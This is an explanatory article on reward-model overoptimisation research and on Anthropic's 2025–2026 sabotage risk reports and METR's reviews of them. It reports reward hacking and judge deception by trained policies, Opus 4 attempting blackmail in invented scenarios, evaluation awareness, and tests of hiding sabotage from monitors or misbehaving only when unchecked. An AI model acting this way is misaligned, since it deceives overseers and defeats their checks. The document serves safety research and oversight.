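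They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the optimised policy gives response x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting policy gives it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a policy gives up 90% of its former responses and makes each of the others ten times as likely, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence.

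The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. The gold reward R, measured from its starting value, followed a different law in each case:

- best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

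The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks. In the first law, βd/α acts like an expansion parameter. It equals 1/2 where the gain peaks and 1 where the gain has fallen back to zero.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Random error alone would not explain it, because if the proxy score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

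### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best of n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The published constants appear only in charts, so this example uses invented ones. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching that point takes about 1,400 samples. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.48, when d = 7.4, or 55 nats.

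The shape of each curve around its peak does not depend on the constants.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Gain left, best of n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.7 | less than none | 0% |

Both curves are flat near the top, so a small overshoot loses little of the gain. But in reinforcement learning the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If a developer in the example estimated β at 0.18 instead of 0.2, the predicted peak would move from 7.4 to 10.3, and stopping there would lose 7% of the possible gain. An estimate of 0.15 would put the predicted peak at 20.1, where none of the gain is left.

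The proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls, so a developer can't detect the fall from the proxy score alone. To detect it, or to fit α and β, the developer needs judgements from outside the training loop, which in practice means asking people again.

Gao and colleagues made one advance prediction. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The extension raised the largest KL divergence tested from about 6 to 10 nats, but increased d by only 30%. They also noted that the reinforcement-learning law probably fails near d = 0 because its slope is infinite there.

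### No universal safe distance

Larger proxies were more robust. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly and α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so the peak came at a greater distance. More training data also helped, but α and β did not follow a clean curve. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

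Gao and colleagues left open how the limit depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. The largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence allowed and M the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful KL divergence but raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

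Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak gains very well, though log M did about as well when the labels contained noise. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a limit in nats for one method cannot be applied to the other. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to quality, which increases the distance without affecting the reward.

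Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a weaker penalty with periodically resetting the point from which the penalty measures distance. In theory the two should be equivalent, and they reached similar proxy rewards, but the resets gave a significantly higher true reward, which shows that the route training takes also matters.

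Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using other language models to judge the answers without seeing the correct ones. Wang recorded the distance at which a judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its initial value to 100%. One pairing of policy and judge reached that point at 5 to 7 nats, and another, with a stronger judge, reached it at 14 to 16 nats.

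The accuracy of some of these policies never rose, so a developer could not have relied on a safe initial stretch of training. With the weakest of the main judges, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100%. Wang therefore distinguishes this from the overoptimisation described in 2022, in which optimising against the proxy helps at first.

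### When a small distance is no protection

People who use a KL limit assume that a policy close to its starting point can't do much damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this is true depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

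If a policy raises the probability of responses with an error above t to 10/t, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, even if those responses are no better than before. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the starting probability of an error above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^−t (light-tailed).

| t | New probability of such a response | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
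|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same proxy reward with less and less KL divergence by producing rarer and more extreme errors. Under any KL limit, however strict, some policy has an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the starting policy. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

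If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty instead lets true utility grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both seemed light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed higher-scoring ones.

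Light tails make the fall in the 2022 experiments harder to explain, since light-tailed errors that are independent of response quality should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments were not independent, because the features that earned an undeserved score also made the response worse. They mention another possibility, that OpenAI's reward models were heavy-tailed. Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but later experiments show that overoptimisation can still happen with a cap.

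### When the policy deceives the gold model

Gao and colleagues also warned that the laws might break down once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model. The policies they tested had at most 6 billion parameters and were too weak to do this.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and smaller judges trained on its verdicts scored responses from 0 to 9. The policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, every policy's gold score eventually fell, as before, while most policies reached the maximum score from the judge used in training. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but a KL penalty did not prevent it.

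With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, and rose quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. When the researchers read one such policy's responses, they found it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The same text also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing. Someone looking only at the gold score would have concluded that this policy was still well short of its peak.

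The gold model is itself a proxy, and a policy can also move outside the range where that model is reliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make this harder by using a panel of three models from different developers that must all agree, but it describes the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

The newer work also counts against the idea, weakly supported by the 2022 experiments, that two proxies equally accurate on a fixed test set would be equally robust. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a judge that scored immediately but had a written marking guide agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, yet policies trained with it still showed the usual rise and fall.

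Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered directly trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. One policy trained by a reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had no special training. These reasoning judges were trained only by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also saw the gold score fall when they trained reasoning judges that way, without examples of the gold judge's reasoning.

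Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested three of these methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and found it in all three.

### Tasks that a program can check

Much recent training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training reasoning models, rewards a correct final answer with 1 and anything else with −1. It drops the KL penalty because reasoning models move far from their starting point anyway. If the checker is always right, moving far from the starting point is no longer a danger, at least for the task being checked.

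Checkers often test less than their designers intend. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained on checkable tasks, including GPT-5, often just listed the trains one by one instead of giving a rule, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which lacked this training, did not.

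Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. Some cite evidence that training tolerates checkers with up to 20% noise, while others cite cases in which training amplifies small flaws (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026).

An experiment with an exactly computable reward suggests that the kind of error explains part of the disagreement. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Only 124,416 situations were possible, so they could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision.

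Training on this exact reward raised the quality of the explanations from 0.731 to 0.871, where 1 is perfect. Another reward came from a lenient checker that tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. With this reward, the model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true quality fell to 0.667. Random errors in the checker, by contrast, mostly weakened what the model learned.

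Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure before full training. They gave each checker pairs of explanations of known quality and recorded how often it preferred the worse one and whether its scores were too generous. They then ran a short pilot to see how often the model already got the maximum reward. The lenient checker preferred the worse explanation about 21% of the time. The audit did not predict how much damage a checker would do, because the amount changed when they repeated the experiment with other models and settings.

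## Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report: a safety argument with written limits

Arunkumar and colleagues could compare their checkers with an exact reward, but a company deciding whether a new AI model is safe to use has no such standard. It argues from incomplete tests of one model, and people may keep relying on the argument after newer models have replaced the one tested. In October 2025 Anthropic published such an argument about Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May, and included a table of circumstances that would cast doubt on it. Before then, no AI developer seems to have published a more explicit statement of where a safety argument stops applying.

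Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers praise the argument for its clear structure and for including some defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. But they want an account of what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They consider this a fundamental concern because developers deliberately improve several of the abilities the model must lack for the argument to hold.

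### Three claims about Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) uses "sabotage risk" for the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument does not cover harm that people deliberately cause with a model. For Opus 4, the company judged the risk "very low but not negligible", though its staff did not agree on a precise probability. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a level set in advance. The report was also practice for a document that Anthropic's policy will require once a model passes a certain threshold of ability in AI research, which Opus 4 had not passed.

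The argument starts from three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require it to act on its own for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next, though it may still act badly in rare, isolated situations.

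Anthropic supports the first claim by citing Opus 4's clear errors on long tasks, even in the kinds of programming where the company had worked hardest to get good performance. It bases the second claim on the first, on experience with earlier models and on three tests of skill at sabotage. The evidence for the third comes mainly from an alignment audit, which combined well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test with hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. In extreme invented scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes attempted blackmail but nearly always described openly what it was doing.

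The three claims depend on each other. A model with dangerous goals could pass the audit by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely because of the second claim, which it believes partly because of the first. All three claims are therefore weaker for a model that is better at long tasks.

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that Anthropic originally planned to make three largely independent arguments, about what the model can do, what it intends, and whether people would stop it in time, so that if one failed, the others would still hold. None of the three was strong enough alone, so the team defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them separately for each of nine routes to catastrophe. The team found the leaking of sensitive information the hardest route to rule out, though also the one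 furthest from direct catastrophe. The report states that its argument depends on the findings about ability, the findings about alignment, and the safeguards, so a large change in any one of them could increase the risk substantially.

### Thirteen claims and what would undermine them

The table of limits appears under the heading "Conclusion and Scope of Applicability". It lists thirteen load-bearing claims and gives at least one example of what would undermine each. This is a condensed version:

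| Claim | Example of what would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every new model in wide use | A newly finetuned model goes into broad use, even if only inside the company |
| Anthropic knows of no further coherent, misaligned goals that would add substantially to the risk | A new audit produces worrying findings |
| The audit can find dangerous goals in models up to Opus 4's level | A study shows that such a model can get through the whole audit, or an audited model attempts something egregious |
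| The ability tests can detect skills that would undermine the audit | A new method brings the failure rate on a sabotage test below half of Opus 4's |
| The model has no new abilities that undermine the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress, or moves largely out of readable text |
| The model is not much weaker than expected | Performance on risky tasks peaks early in finetuning, then declines without a clear explanation |
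| Many people can see how the model behaves | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a setting where one of the nine routes applies |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the work in one such area, and no expert reviews it closely |
| Backdoors in software are hard to insert and use | A model of similar ability inserts an effective one |
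| Stealing the model's parameters is hard | A model of similar ability manages it |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a government with access to Claude relies on any language model in this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic cannot stop it or reduce the risk |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times the reinforcement-learning episodes of the last one covered, or an equivalent jump in pretraining |

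Anthropic presents these conditions as reasons for doubt "in the absence of further investigation and evidence". A model that meets one of them is not necessarily dangerous, and new evidence could bring it back within the range. Anthropic expects to revise and re-approve the whole report for two of the larger changes: a jump in reasoning well beyond three months' worth of progress, and most cases of reasoning outside readable text.

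Several claims could also fail without any change to the model, for instance because a government changed how it uses AI. The argument applies only where all thirteen claims hold, so a reader has to watch all of them, whereas someone using a pendulum formula has to watch only the amplitude. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of still holding after the next release, the chance that all thirteen would hold would be about 51%.

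### What the numbers mean

Five of the limits contain a number.

A new model crosses the three-month limit if its reasoning exceeds that of Opus 4 by as much as the best models improved in three months of early 2025, however long the developer took to build it. There is no standard scale for reasoning, but METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of the size of this gap. According to the forum post *tdko's Shortform*, METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4 at 80 minutes. METR's long-run estimate is that the horizon doubles every 196 days, and three months of growth at that rate would put the limit at about 110 minutes. Its estimate from models since 2024 is a doubling every 109 days, which would put the limit at about 143 minutes.

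That is a small change to detect. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set of tasks, well past the limit. But the 95% interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, near the lower version of the limit. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but a model just beyond the limit would still be hard to tell from one just inside it.

Anthropic admits it was not highly confident that its testers had got the best possible performance out of Opus 4. The limit on sabotage tests covers the possibility that someone later finds a better method. This limit is easier to understand as a success rate. In SHADE-Arena, one of the three tests, a model must finish an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model. Another test measures whether a model can confine its misbehavior to times when nobody is checking.

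| Test | Success rate of Opus 4 | Success rate that would cross the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, reasoning visible | 0% | above 50% |
| SHADE-Arena, no separate reasoning | 17% | above 58.5% |
| SHADE-Arena, private reasoning | 26% | above 63% |
| Misbehaving only when unchecked, easiest cues | 75% | above 88% |

Because Opus 4 usually failed at SHADE-Arena, a model would need a very large improvement to halve its failure rate. It could triple the 17% success rate to 51% and remain inside the range. A limit based on the success rate, such as a doubling, would have given a much earlier warning. For the remaining test, in which a model deliberately does poor research, Anthropic reports how far performance fell and how suspicious the work looked, so it is unclear what half the failure rate would mean.

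A single model generation can cross the limit, however. On the last test in the table, Opus 4's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, succeeded 6.3% of the time. Opus 4 cut that 93.7% failure rate to about a quarter. A reader applying the rule to that step would have had to decide whether the improvement was genuine, since the rule excludes results that more likely reflect a flaw in the test. Anthropic called the increase concerning but noted that the cues in this test were easy to recognise.

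The fivefold limit applies to two stages of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later, and each attempt at a task is called an episode. For pretraining, Anthropic measures the gain in performance, so a more efficient method counts toward the limit. For reinforcement learning, it counts only episodes, so a model trained for the same number of episodes on much longer or harder tasks would still be within the limit.

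This limit is measured from the last model the report covered, while the three-month limit is measured from Opus 4. Three successive models could each have four times as many episodes as the one before, staying within the fivefold limit at every step, and the third would have 64 times as many as Opus 4. The two limits measured from Opus 4 would probably catch such a series if its abilities grew with its training.

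The figure of 25 staff limits how obscurely Anthropic may use a model, but it doesn't measure how closely those people look.

The last number, 5%, is part of an exemption from audits. A newly finetuned model normally needs an audit, but a small "patch" to a model that Anthropic has already evaluated does not if it uses less than 5% of that model's finetuning compute and the company expects no change in alignment. The second condition matters because, as Anthropic writes in the same footnote, even a little finetuning can significantly affect alignment. Some early versions of Opus 4 adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included published transcripts of Anthropic's own experiments. Compute is therefore a weak guide to how much a patch changes a model, and the exemption relies heavily on the company's expectation being right.

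### One successor inside, two outside

Anthropic released three more models before it finished the report, and it applied the table row by row to the first of them, Claude Opus 4.1. Its smaller audit of the model found no major new cause for concern, and the model showed no increase in skill at sabotage on SHADE-Arena. For six of the thirteen claims, Anthropic wrote only that the release of Opus 4.1 changes nothing. For the claim about gradual progress, it called the model a moderate improvement, with some of the details redacted. Anthropic concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1.

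The report reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, without going through the rows. Covering these models would have required at least minor revisions, because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models showed more evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they were being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contains the evidence for the second reason. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, Sonnet 4.5 refused or remarked that something looked like a test. Two outside groups also found an increase in such remarks when they tested an early version. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of outputs, compared with 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references in 58% of cases, compared with 22%.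 But when AISI directly asked the model to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models, so the main change may have been in how often it mentioned being tested.

Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than Claude Sonnet 4 on the main measure of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's audit. But Apollo found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and could not rule out that this partly explained its good results. Anthropic replied that the model's behaviour in testing had matched its behaviour in early use, and that many less obvious test scenarios had never aroused its suspicion. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a passage from that model's system card quoted by the software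 developer Simon Willison.

So a safety argument may not cover a model even when that model looks safer than the ones it does cover. It didn't cover Sonnet 4.5 because people had less reason to trust its test results.

None of the five numerical limits concerns evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness affects two of the claims about the audit, but the examples beside those claims describe other changes. Anthropic noticed it in the text of the test conversations, late in the external review of the report. Someone who checked Haiku 4.5 only against the five numbers might have concluded that the report covered the model.

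The range was also short compared with the time it took to write the report. Bowman estimates that the work took about six months and expects later reports to go faster. If AI progress continues at its early-2025 pace, a new model would cross the three-month limit about three months after Opus 4 appeared, so a report that takes six months would describe a model the company has already surpassed.

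### METR's objection to the second claim

Before publication, METR read the unredacted report, questioned Anthropic in writing and in calls, and interviewed one employee. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorses the conclusion about Opus 4. METR also agreed, partly on the basis of redacted information, that Opus 4.1 fell within the report's scope. It agreed that the risk would be low for any other model within that scope. It listed nine minor and three significant issues but thought none would change the conclusion. None of the issues was an objection to the numbers in the table.

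The second claim is that Opus 4 cannot reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks. One minor issue is that Anthropic did not define "complex" beyond a couple of examples, such as sabotaging an experiment, so it is unclear which tasks the claim covers. METR suggested defining the claim by task length, so that it would rule out hidden misbehaviour on tasks longer than some number of minutes. Testers could then check that number for each new model.

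In a related criticism that it rated significant, METR said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed for some of the nine routes, mainly targeted sabotage of safety research and the poisoning of training data. The safety argument depends on sabotage being harder than anything the model can do undetected. Unless both levels of difficulty are measured, nobody can tell how large the safety margin is or how fast it is shrinking.

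METR mainly objected that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a goal, may not be complex. A model might do either almost automatically, without writing out any reasoning for people to read. If so, the second claim would not cover these behaviours, and the audit would deserve less trust than Anthropic gave it. METR still thought this gap was unlikely to lead to significant risk, because earlier models had caused no serious trouble and Opus 4's abilities were limited.

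Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would make its readable reasoning weaker evidence. When METR asked for details during the review, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The table has no row for this assumption. As with evaluation awareness, a list of limits can miss the assumptions its writers believe are safe. METR also recommended stating which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence proved wrong.

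### Why five?

The report does not derive the factor of five, the three months, the halved failure rate, the 25 staff or the 5%. Scaling laws do not supply the factor of five either. By the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, five times the computing power, divided evenly between model size and text, lowers the reducible loss by about 25%, but the formula does not predict whether an audit that worked before the increase will work after it.

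Such numbers are defensible because a limit used as a warning does not have to mark exactly where the argument fails, as long as it falls within the range where the argument holds. A limit that comes too early creates some unnecessary work, but only a modest amount, since crossing it leads to more investigation rather than a ban. Particle physicists do much the same when they keep only the events well below the energy at which they assume a theory breaks down.

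The defence works only if there is reason to think that five is inside the true range. Anthropic's reason is that earlier models had behaved in use much as they had in testing, and that the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 was, in its view, too small for a dramatic difference. It redacted its estimate of how large that step was in computing power, so public readers can't tell whether the limit stays within past experience. It does if the step was fivefold or more, but if the step was twofold, the limit allows a larger jump than the evidence covers. METR saw the estimate and agreed with the decision to redact it, but could not directly verify the figure.

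Success on the test of misbehaving only when unchecked rose from 6.3% to 75% during a step that Anthropic describes as moderate. This is a reason for caution, because one relevant skill can improve suddenly while overall progress is gradual, much as a model's success on a long task can jump while its accuracy per step improves smoothly. The separate limit on sabotage tests helps with such sudden improvements, but only in skills that someone has thought to test.

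### Which limits an outsider can check

Written limits are more useful to regulators and the public if people outside the company can tell when a model crosses one. The five numbers differ greatly in how easily outsiders can tell.

| Limit | Starting point | What someone outside Anthropic can check |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of progress in reasoning | Opus 4 | A rough estimate from public test scores |
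| Less than half the failure rate on sabotage tests | Opus 4 | Similar tests, given access to the model |
| Fivefold increase in training | The last model covered | Only what Anthropic discloses |
| Fewer than 25 staff with visibility | None | Only what Anthropic discloses |
| Exemption below 5% of finetuning compute | The model already evaluated | Only what Anthropic discloses |

Some of the other rows are easier. The two about governments and rival developers explicitly mention credible reports or information, which could come from journalists. Outside researchers could also show that a model can get through an audit. Anthropic has begun to study this itself. In 2026 it trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, to find out whether its audits would expose them.

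Testers with access can look for sabotage directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell the tests from real use, an ability that had led Anthropic to leave Sonnet 4.5 out of its report. Their results bear on the third claim, about goals, but not on how many episodes a model was trained on or how many people watch it work.

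The limits that apply earliest are also the hardest to observe from outside. Anthropic knows the size of a training run before it starts, but it can get test scores only once there is a model to test. When a company uses a model internally before release, outsiders may not know the model exists. METR could examine more than the public could, but Anthropic gave it access voluntarily and decided which figures to share.

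## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: what happened when models outgrew the evidence

Anthropic's 2025 report covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Over the next ten months, the company assessed several models that were more capable than these and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developer intended).

| Published | Most capable models covered | Anthropic's rating |
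|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings have no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means two or ten times the risk of "very low". In April, Anthropic added that it would probably have to work faster on safeguards to keep the risks low.

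Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, requires a sabotage report once a model passes a certain threshold of ability in AI research. Anthropic had come to regard judgements about that threshold as "difficult and subjective", so it committed to writing a report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote the Opus 4.6 report to meet that commitment. The commitment removed the need for one uncertain measurement, but the argument about sabotage still relied on others. METR (2026) used its own very uncertain estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon when it reviewed the report.

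Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* treated sabotage as one threat among several. Its argument about sabotage started from experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers had found it to produce subtly misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic turned to its tests of the model itself only after presenting this evidence.

### The right conclusion on weak evidence

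In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but judged that the section did not adequately support it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic's staff described their use of the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Its earlier research had shown that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Such details matter in a small survey. Even if all 15 people in a sample answer no, the true share of similar staff who would answer yes could be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence.

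METR's objection to the argument itself proved more important later. METR pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. Even if AI only doubles the pace of research and people remain in charge, they have half as long to test each generation of models before the next one arrives.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what it had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. Its own tests showed that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. This is good evidence, but it comes too late to inform a release decision. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had already assessed a stronger model, Mythos Preview.

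Testing before release was also becoming less informative. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure in a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. The tasks alone did not settle the question, so METR relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

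### How eight claims lead to one rating

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes the situation as of 15 July. Its misalignment section covers eight routes to catastrophe and makes eight main claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's checks without leaving evidence.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind people have already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of situations, so it should show up in training or tests, while unknown context-dependent misalignment may be too narrow to show up. The risk from each kind is the product of the probability that it exists, the harm it would cause, and the fraction of that harm that nobody would prevent.

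| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic calculates the total risk by adding the three products, the risk from routes it hasn't listed, and the risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose. Claim 7 is that the list of routes is good enough, and Claim 8 is that this last risk is low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Claim 8 alone keeps the total from being "very low", because a sum can't be smaller than any of its parts.

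Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition but hard to use unless someone can measure the factors. It does show which part of the total each claim affects. But it could mislead a reader who treats the factors as independent, because most of them depend on Claim 1. If models can hide what they do, a clean test record is weaker evidence against misalignment, and people are less likely to stop it.

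Some invented numbers illustrate how large this effect can be. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of severe pervasive misalignment and a 50% chance that nobody prevents the resulting catastrophe. The risk is then 0.5%. If Claim 1 is false, suppose these chances are 5% and 90%, which makes the risk 4.5%. Someone who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should put the overall risk at 0.9%, and half of that comes from the 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail along with Claim 1.

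Claim 3 also depends on how models are trained. Anthropic considered it somewhat unlikely that its training had produced unknown pervasive misalignment. Two weeks after the report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a model trained on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model was willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at its task. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations, which suggests that removing flawed environments helps.

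That removal was incomplete. In April Anthropic had stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, the kind of pressure METR had asked about in 2025.

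Mowshowitz is most critical of Claim 7. He argues that answering the eight listed routes is little evidence about the unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. The eight would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had tested its safeguards against them only after designing the safeguards, just as researchers test a scaling law on large training runs they left out of the fit.

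### Why the rating rose

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims alone implied a "very low" risk from the listed routes, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating was a crude way to allow for errors in the argument itself, and the size of the increase was a judgement.

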